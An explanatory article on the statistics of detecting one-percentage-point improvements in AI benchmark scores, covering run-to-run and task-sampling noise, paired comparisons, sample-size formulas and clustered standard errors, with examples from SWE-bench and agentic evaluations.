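# Detecting One-Point Capability Improvements in AI Evaluations, and Why Long Agentic Tasks Make It Hard

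## What it means to detect a one-point improvement

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks and a rule for deciding whether an AI system has succeeded at each one. The system's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. Developers compare scores to find out whether a new model or a change to an old one is an improvement, and outside evaluators compare them to track what AI systems can do. The differences are often small, such as 60% versus 61%, and differences that small can also arise by luck. Detecting a one-point improvement means showing that luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The difficulty depends on the number of tasks, how many times each system tries them, and what the evaluator wants to claim.

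### What a score estimates

Suppose a benchmark consists of 500 software issues, like SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of AI systems that write code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The issue is usually a bug report or feature request, as in *SWE-bench* (2023), the larger benchmark from which OpenAI selected the 500. The system receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The result is then determined by running software tests that the system never sees. Some of these tests failed before human programmers fixed the issue and must now pass. Others passed both before and after the human fix and must still pass, so a fix that breaks something else counts as a failure. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" at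 the top of its page *SWE-bench Verified*, so this example uses the benchmark's format but not its results.

An agent (an AI model equipped with tools) that repairs 300 of the 500 issues scores 60%. One percentage point (a *point*, for short) equals five issues on this benchmark, so an agent that repairs 305 scores 61%.

The 60% score is the result of a single run. The same agent might repair 294 or 307 of the same issues tomorrow, since AI models do not behave identically each time. The agent's underlying success rate on each task is more stable. It is perhaps 90% on one task and 50% on another, to use the figures from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The average of these rates over all the tasks is *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. We can't observe pass@1 directly, so we use the score to estimate it. Researchers often treat the two as the same. *On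 Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most researchers try each task exactly once and publish the fraction solved as pass@1.

An *attempt* is one try by one agent at one task (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). A *run* is one attempt at each task in the benchmark. The 300 repairs above came from one run of 500 attempts.

### Three readings of "a 1% improvement"

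People use the phrase for three different quantities, and the gap between them depends on where the score starts.

| Reading | Starting at 60% (300 of 500) | Starting at 98% (490 of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 61%, or 5 more issues | 99%, or 5 more issues |
| A 1% relative gain in the score | 60.6%, or 3 more issues | 98.98%, or 4.9 more issues |
| A 1% cut in the error rate | 60.4%, or 2 more issues | 98.02%, or 0.1 more issues |

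At 60%, the three readings give gains of the same order of magnitude. At 98%, a one-point gain and a 1% relative gain are nearly the same, while a 1% cut in the error rate amounts to one extra issue solved in ten full runs, which no realistic evaluation could detect. A one-point gain at 98% also halves the agent's error rate, from ten failures to five. Anthropic warns that near the top of a scale, where only the hardest tasks remain, a large advance in capability can look like a small rise in the score. Leaderboards and model announcements usually report points, and a 1% improvement here means one point unless otherwise noted.

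### Chance error, with coins

Suppose coin A lands heads 50% of the time and coin B 51%, and someone who doesn't know this tosses each coin 100 times. Coin A will give 50 heads on average, but a typical result will miss that average by about 5. This typical chance error is called the *standard error*, and here it is about 5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same arithmetic for a model that answers half of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, to show that a rival with 52 correct answers is not reliably better. The difference between the two coins' results has a larger standard error, about 7 points, because it includes chance error from both. With only 100 tosses of each coin, a true lead of one point is therefore too small to detect reliably.

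The tester needs a rule, such as declaring the coins different only when the gap in heads exceeds some threshold. The *false-positive rate* is how often the rule declares a difference between identical coins. Researchers conventionally accept 5%, which here puts the threshold at about 14 points. *Power* is how often the rule finds a difference of a stated size when that difference exists, and the usual target is 80%. For the true difference of one point, this experiment's power is only about 5%, so the tester would declare a difference hardly more often than if the coins were identical.

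The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that can be detected with a given design at the chosen power and false-positive rate. With 100 tosses per coin, it is about 20 points. This is higher than the threshold of 14 because a coin with a true lead of exactly 14 points would show a smaller lead about half the time. The minimum falls slowly as tosses are added. With 10,000 tosses per coin, a hundred times as many, it is about 2 points, which is still too large to reliably detect the difference between these two coins.

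Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. If the tester reports "no significant difference" after 100 tosses, she has learned that coin B is probably not 30 points better, but almost nothing about whether it is one point better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the same quantities for language-model benchmarks, with questions in place of tosses.

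### Two sources of chance error

An agent's probability of success differs from task to task, and somebody chose which tasks went into the benchmark. Chance therefore affects the score through both the selection of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. The made-up results below come from two agents that each tried the same five tasks in each of three runs, where 1 is a success and 0 is a failure.

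| Task | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | A, run 3 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | B, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Agent A leads by 20 points in the first run and agent B leads by 40 in the second, although neither the agents nor the tasks changed. This is *run-to-run noise*, the variation in the score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. It comes from tasks such as 2 and 3, on which an agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others. Averaging over runs reduces it. Over all three runs, A succeeds in 7 of 15 attempts (47%) and B in 9 (60%).

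But B's 13-point lead comes entirely from task 4, which B always solves and A never does. If the benchmark's builders had instead picked a task on which the agents perform as they do on task 3, the averages would be reversed, with A at 60% and B at 47%. This is *task-sampling noise*, the variation that arises because the benchmark contains these tasks and not other equally suitable ones. Running each of the five tasks a thousand times would neither reduce this noise nor reveal it, because every run uses the same five tasks.

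Wang calls run-to-run noise "prediction noise" and task-sampling noise "data noise". Miller writes the score on task *i* as *s<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the average score the agent would reach over endless attempts at that task and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the random deviation from that average on a particular attempt. Run-to-run noise is the spread of the *ε* terms. Task-sampling noise comes from the spread of the *x* terms, which exists because some tasks are harder than others. The variances of the two kinds of noise (the squares of their standard errors) add up to the total variance of the score. Running more attempts per task reduces only the variance due to *ε*, while adding more tasks reduces both variances.

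A *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between the agents on each task before averaging, also removes some of the noise. Tasks 1 and 5 affect both agents equally, so they don't contribute to the difference between their scores, and a lucky draw of easy tasks would raise both scores together. Wang gives the example of two students, one who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier, so the same gap would be better evidence of a difference in ability if both students had taken the same exam.

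Everything above concerns random error. A *systematic error* shifts the score in the same direction every time, as when a broken test rejects correct repairs, and averaging does not reduce it.

### How an agentic task differs from a question

In an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, the model reads a prompt and writes an answer, which a grader marks. In an *agentic task*, the model takes many steps with tools in an environment before anyone scores the result. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it works from at each step) and runs its loop of actions. Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold for software issues, in which the model takes one action at a time and sees the output before taking the next. The model works inside an isolated container with no network access, where it can run commands, view and edit files, and apply patches.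 It continues until it finishes or uses up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its scaffold. A one-point gain for the agent may come from either part, so an evaluator who wants to attribute the gain to the model has to keep the scaffold the same.

Randomness can also affect agentic tasks in more ways. A model normally picks each token at random from a set of weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason and colleagues explain that even at a temperature of zero, an agent does not repeat itself exactly, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the hardware still introduce small variations. The environment may add more variation through the timing and results of tool calls. If a slightly different command early on returns a different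 output, the model uses that output to choose its next step, and the agent can end up working in different files on two attempts at the same issue.

A long agentic attempt usually gives the evaluator a single pass or fail. For some multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can avoid run-to-run noise by reading off the probability that the model assigns to the correct option instead of sampling an answer, as Miller recommends. The evaluator can't read off the probability of success for an attempt with a hundred tool calls, so they have to repeat the attempt, which takes minutes to days depending on the task.

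### "Better on these tasks" and "better on tasks of this kind"

With enough runs, an evaluator could establish beyond reasonable doubt that agent B beats agent A on the five tasks in the table, but that would be of little use to someone with a sixth task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed list of tasks, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential tasks similar to those on the list. Estimates of benchmark accuracy are subject only to run-to-run noise, while estimates of generalized accuracy are also subject to task-sampling noise. The same data can therefore show that B is better on these five tasks without showing that it is better on tasks of this kind. NIST, the US standards institute that published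 the work, points out this possibility in its own summary.

Sometimes the narrow claim is enough. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with public questions, where the whole aim is to know those questions, and famous open problems in mathematics, which matter individually. Similarly, a developer may only want to know whether last night's change broke anything on a standard list of checks. But people mostly read a benchmark score as a sign of ability, and they are then making the wide claim, whether or not they have the data to support it.

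The wide claim also rests on Miller's assumption that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". Real benchmarks are rarely built that way. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI first discarded tasks that its reviewers considered unfair or unclear, then kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour, and filled the remaining places at random. So "tasks of this kind" means, at most, well-specified issues in popular Python projects, with a mix of difficulty that OpenAI chose. Even with a small standard error, a lead on these tasks does not establish a lead in software engineering generally.

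The narrow claim requires many attempts, and the wide claim requires many tasks as well. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises testers to choose numbers of tasks and attempts that balance statistical power against budget. This is fairly easy with short questions, because another thousand questions or a tenth run costs little. Long agentic tasks limit both numbers, because each attempt is slow and expensive and each new task needs a working environment and a reliable test of success. A benchmark of such tasks may have only 50 of them, so each task is worth two points and a single run cannot show a one-point difference.

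## Why small differences matter, and when they do not

Running enough tasks and attempts to detect a one-point difference is worthwhile only if someone would act on the result. A developer deciding whether to keep a change to a model has more use for that precision than a customer choosing between two finished products. A forecaster tracking progress over years may have no use for it.

### Development proceeds in small steps

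A better model results from many decisions about training data, training methods and scaffolds. To make one, developers often run an *ablation*, building the system with and without one component and comparing the scores. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report more than a hundred of these experiments, run to find out which training examples make a model a better agent. For each option, they generated 10,000 examples of an agent at work, trained a small model on them, and ran it three times on each of three agentic benchmarks with about 100 tasks each.

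The first decision, where to get the training tasks, made a large difference. A model trained on the best of 95 sources solved 32% of the software issues, and one trained on the worst solved none. In most of the later decisions, the options differed by a few points or less. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) reports a gain of similar size on SWE-bench Verified, where a small model resolved eight more of the 500 issues when the researchers gave it a workflow written for the specific problem.

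| Change | Before | After | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a problem-specific workflow (*Lean4AgenticRL*) | 42.4% | 44.0% | 1.6 |
| Draw training tasks from four sources, not one (Raoof and colleagues) | 16.7% | 18.2% | 1.5 |
| Draw them from four sources, not two (same) | 18.1% | 18.2% | 0.1 |
| Pick tasks that drew long answers from GPT-5, not random tasks (same) | 14.1% | 17.4% | 3.3 |
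| Drop attempts under five turns, not attempts that timed out (same) | 18.4% | 19.9% | 1.5 |

Raoof and colleagues average their scores over three benchmarks. Their published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between two such averages, so the team could not tell whether four sources were better than two. They chose four, which was reasonable because picking the worse of two nearly equal options makes almost no difference.

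The harm from noisy measurement appears when a team makes many such choices. Suppose it tries twenty changes, of which ten would add a point and ten would take one away, and it keeps every change that scores higher in testing. With perfect measurement, it gains 10 points. With a standard error of 1.2 points, it keeps about eight of the good changes and two of the bad ones, and gains 6. If it tests only on the 100 software issues, where the standard error of a difference is about 2.3 points, it gains between 3 and 4. Real gains don't simply add up. These standard errors are also too small for this purpose, because they reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks and leave out task-sampling noise.

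The team in this example keeps whichever changes look better, without testing each one for significance, and more precise measurements still improve the final model. So a developer can benefit from measurements with much less precision than the conventional 80% power requires. A published claim that a particular component helps should meet a higher standard, because other people will build on it and it is easy to misjudge a gap of 1.6 points from a single run.

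Developers do seem to value this kind of precision. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that laboratories prioritise and try to improve on about 50 evaluations, and he calls statistical power the real product of a good internal evaluation. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, the models' developers tested on more examples where a benchmark was noisy and removed some benchmarks altogether. *Signal and Noise* (2025) divides the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by the variation in one model's score over the last 30 saved versions from its training. Between benchmarks of the same ability, it recommends the one with the higher ratio. All of this is easier early in training, when developers test mostly on short questions.

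### Losses behind a higher average

When Raoof and colleagues went from one source of training tasks to four, the model's score on one set of terminal tasks (work done by typing commands) rose from 4.5% to 8.2%, while its score on software issues fell from 30.7% to 29.3%. The average went up, but the drop on software issues is well within the noise, so this result doesn't show whether the new mix made the model slightly worse at repairing software.

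Once a product is in use, its customers may notice such losses before the developer does. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to keep final responses under 100 words unless the task required more, and to write even less between tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. While investigating user complaints, the company removed lines of the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, two models scored 3% lower with the instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

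The broader set detected what the first had missed, so the case is at least as good a reason to test more skills as to test each one more precisely. Both draw on the same budget. Testing more skills also produces more false alarms. A team that checks twenty skills at the usual 5% false-positive rate should expect an average of one false alarm per release even if nothing has changed.

An earlier case is closer to the scale of a single point. In August 2025, a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. Even if every one of those requests had produced a wrong answer, the model's score on ordinary questions would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. The share of affected requests later rose to 16% in the worst hour, and two other bugs overlapped with this one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) acknowledges that its evaluations missed what users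 were reporting and that the company "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". The company has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one.

### The target shrinks near the ceiling

A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to deal with them. Bowman and Dahl (2021) use this fact in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* to argue that a benchmark should be able to detect any difference that matters in practice. They suggest that on a benchmark that is difficult for current systems, one point, such as the step from 80% to 81%, might be an acceptable minimum detectable difference, and that a few thousand examples would usually be enough to detect it.

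But as systems improve, the same relative progress adds fewer points to the score. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of the errors. At 98%, removing 5% of the errors raises the score only to 98.1%, and Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting this takes a hundred times as much data. That estimate may be too high. A difference one tenth the size needs a hundred times the data if chance variation stays the same, but scores vary less near the ceiling. For two systems tested on separate samples of questions, the standard formula gives about twelve times as much data. Either amount is far more than a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified provides, where a tenth of a point is half an issue.

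The last few points on a benchmark are also doubtful measures of ability. Lambert observes that most benchmarks saturate at 90 to 95% instead of 100%, and that incorrect answer keys are common. If the answer key has errors, a system that climbs from 98% to 99% may only have learned to reproduce them. Bowman and Dahl proposed making benchmarks much harder, much larger, or both. For agentic tasks, making them harder is usually better because adding tasks is so expensive. Harder tasks also lower scores to a range where one point is a sensible target.

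### Compounding over many steps

Small gains can also matter because long tasks multiply them. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with the same probability *p* whatever happened before, and one failure ruins the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Setting this to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

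*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 91% | 7.3 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |

At 90%, one more point of per-step accuracy adds less than one step to the length of task a model can finish. At 98%, one more point doubles that length, and at 99%, half a point doubles it again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of tasks models can finish grows exponentially.

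Their experiments test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. Each model received a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far.

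These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. In another test, Sinha and colleagues let leading models of 2025 reason, and measured the most words each could add up in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula applied exactly, GPT-5 would have succeeded on about 99.99% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on about 99.95%. GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long, even though no ordinary test of single steps would reveal a gap of 0.04 points.

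The formula assumes that steps are independent and that a single mistake is fatal. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only to derive the formula, and their own results contradict the first. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers, and found that models without reasoning made more mistakes when they saw more mistakes in their own past output. This was true of larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The formula therefore overestimates how well some models do on long tasks, because their success rate per step falls as the task goes on.

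The formula is too harsh for many real tasks, because agents correct themselves. A coding agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and tries again. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the bugs of August 2025 partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores self-correction. Unrepaired errors still compound, though. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and the formula gives 693 steps instead of 69. Repairing nineteen out of twenty would double that. A small improvement in noticing errors therefore helps as much as a small improvement in avoiding them, but a test of isolated steps measures only how well an agent avoids them.

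Improvements measured in one part of an agent system often fail to improve the outcome of the whole task, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports.

Because of compounding, a difference of half a point per *step* can be important, but on long tasks it also produces a large difference in the score. Take a benchmark of 69-step tasks that obey the formula. An agent with a 99% success rate per step scores 50% and one with 99.5% scores 71%, so even a modest benchmark could distinguish them. A one-point lead on that benchmark, 51% against 50%, corresponds to a difference of only 0.03 points per step, and lengthens the task completed half the time from 69 steps to 71. Compounding is therefore a good reason to test on long tasks, but it gives little reason to chase single points on them.

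### Four days of progress

People who use benchmarks to follow the field over time need much less precision. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. That is a gain of 57 points, or about one point every four days.

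At that rate, an evaluator whose score is off by two points misdates the state of the art by little more than a week, which hardly matters for a trend over a year. Systematic errors are a bigger worry. OpenAI estimates, for example, that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

The amount of time that one point represents varies a lot. Useful Machines, a website that summarises OpenAI's findings, reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At that rate, one point represents about a month of progress, so the same two-point error would put the evaluator off by about two months. The length of the period matters too. Someone who asks whether progress on SWE-bench Pro slowed down *last month* has to distinguish a gain of about seven points from one of perhaps three or four, which requires measurements almost as precise as a developer's.

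### Choosing between two models

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, both mainly for coding. Lambert says the tiny gaps between their headline scores "settled nothing about which model to use". In practice, he treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise. He adds that companies also test with different prompts and scaffolds, and repeating the runs would not correct for that.

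More precise scores might not have helped Lambert. In *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he explains that he barely looked at the scores and compared the models by working with them. He found Codex slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, but he preferred Claude because it needed less supervision on mundane jobs. He also thought Opus 4.6 was another step in the right direction, though SWE-bench Verified showed no improvement. The newsletter thezvi gives 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.9% for its predecessor.

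The same post contains a counterexample. Lambert reports that many of his most trusted friends in AI swear by Codex because it can be a "tiny bit better". For an expert who already supervises agents well and gives them hard problems, a small edge in ability may outweigh everything else. Lambert hadn't been able to get that benefit himself.

Statisticians distinguish *statistical* significance, which concerns whether a difference is real, from *practical* importance, which concerns whether it's large enough to care about. With enough data, an evaluator can establish a difference of a tenth of a point that no user would notice. A developer can also detect a small loss and underestimate how much users will mind it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the company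 had found a slight loss of ability in exchange for much faster answers on most tasks. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and a month later Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

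## How many tasks and runs the statistics require

To detect a one-point gain, an evaluator has to decide how many tasks to use and how many times each agent should attempt each task. Miller gives a formula that relates both numbers to the smallest difference the test can detect. The formula separates task-sampling noise from run-to-run noise.

### The noise in one score

On a pass-or-fail task, an agent has some underlying success rate *x*, and a single attempt has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*). That is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Let σ² be the average of these variances over the tasks, and let Var(*x*) be the variance of the success rates themselves. With *n* tasks drawn at random and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the score is

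(Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*) / *n*

In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then Var(*x*) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, so run-to-run noise makes up two thirds of the variance of a single run. Averaging two runs per task removes a third of that variance, averaging four removes half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. On 500 tasks, the standard error falls from 2.2 points with one run per task toward 1.3 points as more runs are added.

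Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce run-to-run noise. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so a question it used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples Var(*x*), the variance of that chance across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from a single run is as noisy as before, and averaging over repeated runs no longer reduces the noise.

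### What pairing removes

If two agents attempt separate samples of tasks, the variances of their scores simply add up. A paired comparison cancels whatever affects both agents equally, and what remains of the task-sampling noise is the variance of the *difference* between the two success rates, which Miller calls ω²:

ω² = Var(*x*<sub>A</sub>) + Var(*x*<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>)

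The covariance is large when the same tasks are easy for both agents. If agent B were exactly one point better than agent A on every task, ω² would be zero. If B were much better on half the tasks and almost as much worse on the other half, ω² would be large, even though B's average lead might still be one point.

Pairing does nothing about run-to-run noise, because one agent's luck on a task is independent of the other's. The variance of the paired difference is therefore

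(ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / *n*

where each agent has its own σ² and its own number of attempts per task.

Miller's examples use ω² = 1/9, which he mistakenly derives from a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' success rates. His formula gives 1/12 (half the unpaired value of 1/6) for a correlation of 0.5, and 1/9 for a correlation of one third. The calculations below keep 1/9 to match his published figures. Using 1/12 would lower the task counts by a quarter with no run-to-run noise, and by about 6% with one attempt per task.

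### From noise to a number of tasks

To keep false positives to 5%, the evaluator declares a difference only when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 times the standard error (SE) of the paired difference, in either direction. For the evaluator to detect a real difference 80% of the time, the true gap must exceed this threshold by another 0.84 SE, because the measured gap falls more than 0.84 SE below the true one only 20% of the time. The minimum detectable difference, δ, is the sum of the two, or about 2.8 SE. In the coin example, SE was 7 points, so δ was about 20 points.

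In general notation, α is the false-positive rate and 1 − β is the power. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 are then *z*<sub>α/2</sub> and *z*<sub>β</sub>, the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2 and β. Putting the formula for the variance into δ = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) SE and solving for *n* gives the number of tasks:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

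At the conventional settings, the first factor is 7.85.

Miller first applies this formula to scores with no run-to-run noise, which some question-and-answer tests can produce. With ω² = 1/9 and a target difference of three points, *n* is 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. He therefore suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions.

His second example has a fixed list of 198 questions and run-to-run noise of σ² = 1/6 for each model. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 for 198 questions; the printed values fit 200.) The detectable difference falls by less than half because extra answers per question don't reduce the ω² term.

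The formula squares the gap to be detected, so halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks required. The standard error must also halve, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Detecting a one-point gap instead of a three-point gap therefore requires nine times as many questions as the original 969.

### What one point requires

Detecting a one-point improvement therefore requires 8,721 tasks if run-to-run noise is zero. It rarely is on agentic tasks, so the next table uses σ² = 1/6 for each agent, as in Miller's second example.

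| Attempts per task by each agent | Tasks needed to detect one point | Total attempts by both agents | Minimum detectable difference with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,900 | 69,800 | 8.4 points |
| 2 | 21,800 | 87,200 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | 15,300 | 122,100 | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 11,300 | 226,800 | 4.8 points |
| Unlimited | 8,700 | Unlimited | 4.2 points |

Repeating attempts at each task reduces the number of tasks needed but raises the total number of attempts. An evaluator with unlimited tasks would therefore try each one once. In practice evaluators run out of tasks, and then repetition is the only way to gain precision. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, repetition can't improve precision beyond 4.2 points.

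Miller's values are invented, and real agents might be more alike. For 500 tasks to support a general one-point claim, ω² has to be below 0.0064, even with unlimited repetition. Taking the square root, this means that the gap between the two agents' success rates on a task typically differs from its average by no more than about 8 points, compared with 33 points when ω² = 1/9. If success rates are spread evenly, the limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96 between the two agents' rates. Two versions of one agent that differ by a small change might meet this condition, but two models from different companies probably wouldn't.

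Meeting the condition is necessary to support the claim, but not sufficient. Even if ω² were half the limit, each agent would have to attempt each of the 500 tasks about 105 times to reduce the run-to-run noise enough.

The narrow claim, that B beats A on these 500 tasks, needs less data because ω² drops out of the formula. With the same σ², 53 runs of each agent per task would be enough, or 53,000 attempts in total. Only the total number of attempts matters for this claim, so with 50 tasks it would take 524 runs of each agent per task, which is about the same total.

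Anyone planning a real test needs estimates of ω² and σ². Miller estimates them from earlier results with many attempts per task, because the two kinds of noise can't be separated with only one attempt per task. Jarmak recommends running a pilot experiment and then adding a margin, because the pilot's estimates are uncertain.

### Counting disagreements

A test with one attempt per task is simpler to plan. The difference on each task is 1, 0 or −1, and the sum ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² almost equals *d*, the share of tasks that exactly one agent solves. The minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 √(*d*/*n*). Miller's numbers imply that *d* is 44%.

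The measured share of items on which two systems disagree can be much lower. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, pairs of the five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest detectable difference between two such systems is still 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap among the five, 2.8 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the formula to methods for choosing which frames of a video to show a model. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable differences are 8.3 to 10.4 points, while researchers report gains of 1 to 5 points for these methods. With 900 questions, the minimum is still above 4 points.

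Detecting a one-point lead also takes a minimum number of tasks, however similar the agents are. The exact version of the paired test treats each disagreement, a task that only one agent solves, as a coin toss. Suppose agent A repairs 300 of 500 software issues, and agent B repairs the same 300 and five more. All five disagreements favor B, but five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. B's one-point lead is therefore not statistically significant, even though B repaired every issue that A did. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compares ways of making agents more reliable on benchmarks of 60 tasks each, points out that the test needs at least six disagreements in the same direction. It gives 800 as the number of tasks needed for 80% power to detect a one-point lead, if the better agent solves every task that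 the other does. With 60 tasks, that power is zero to three decimal places.

### Related tasks count for less

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the second question about a passage adds less information than the first.

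*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two questions' deviations from the average score, divides by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the score. If an agent tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the answers within a group are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same. For a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the same correction to the differences between the agents' scores on each question.

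Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Because precision depends on the square root of the number of questions, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

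For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the details of fixed templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard error of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. About three quarters of the variance lay between templates, so extra variants of a template added little information about the model's score.

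Software issues from the same project are much less alike. Across 129 systems with published results on SWE-bench Verified, the median share of variance between projects was only 3.4%. Forty issues from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 issues drawn at random from the whole benchmark. But even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. The benchmark's 500 issues come from 12 projects, an average of 42 each, so with ρ = 0.034 the design effect is about 2.4. If the claim is about Python projects in general, the 500 issues count as roughly 210 independent ones for a single system's score. Differences in project size reduce that number further. For a paired difference, the number could be higher or lower.

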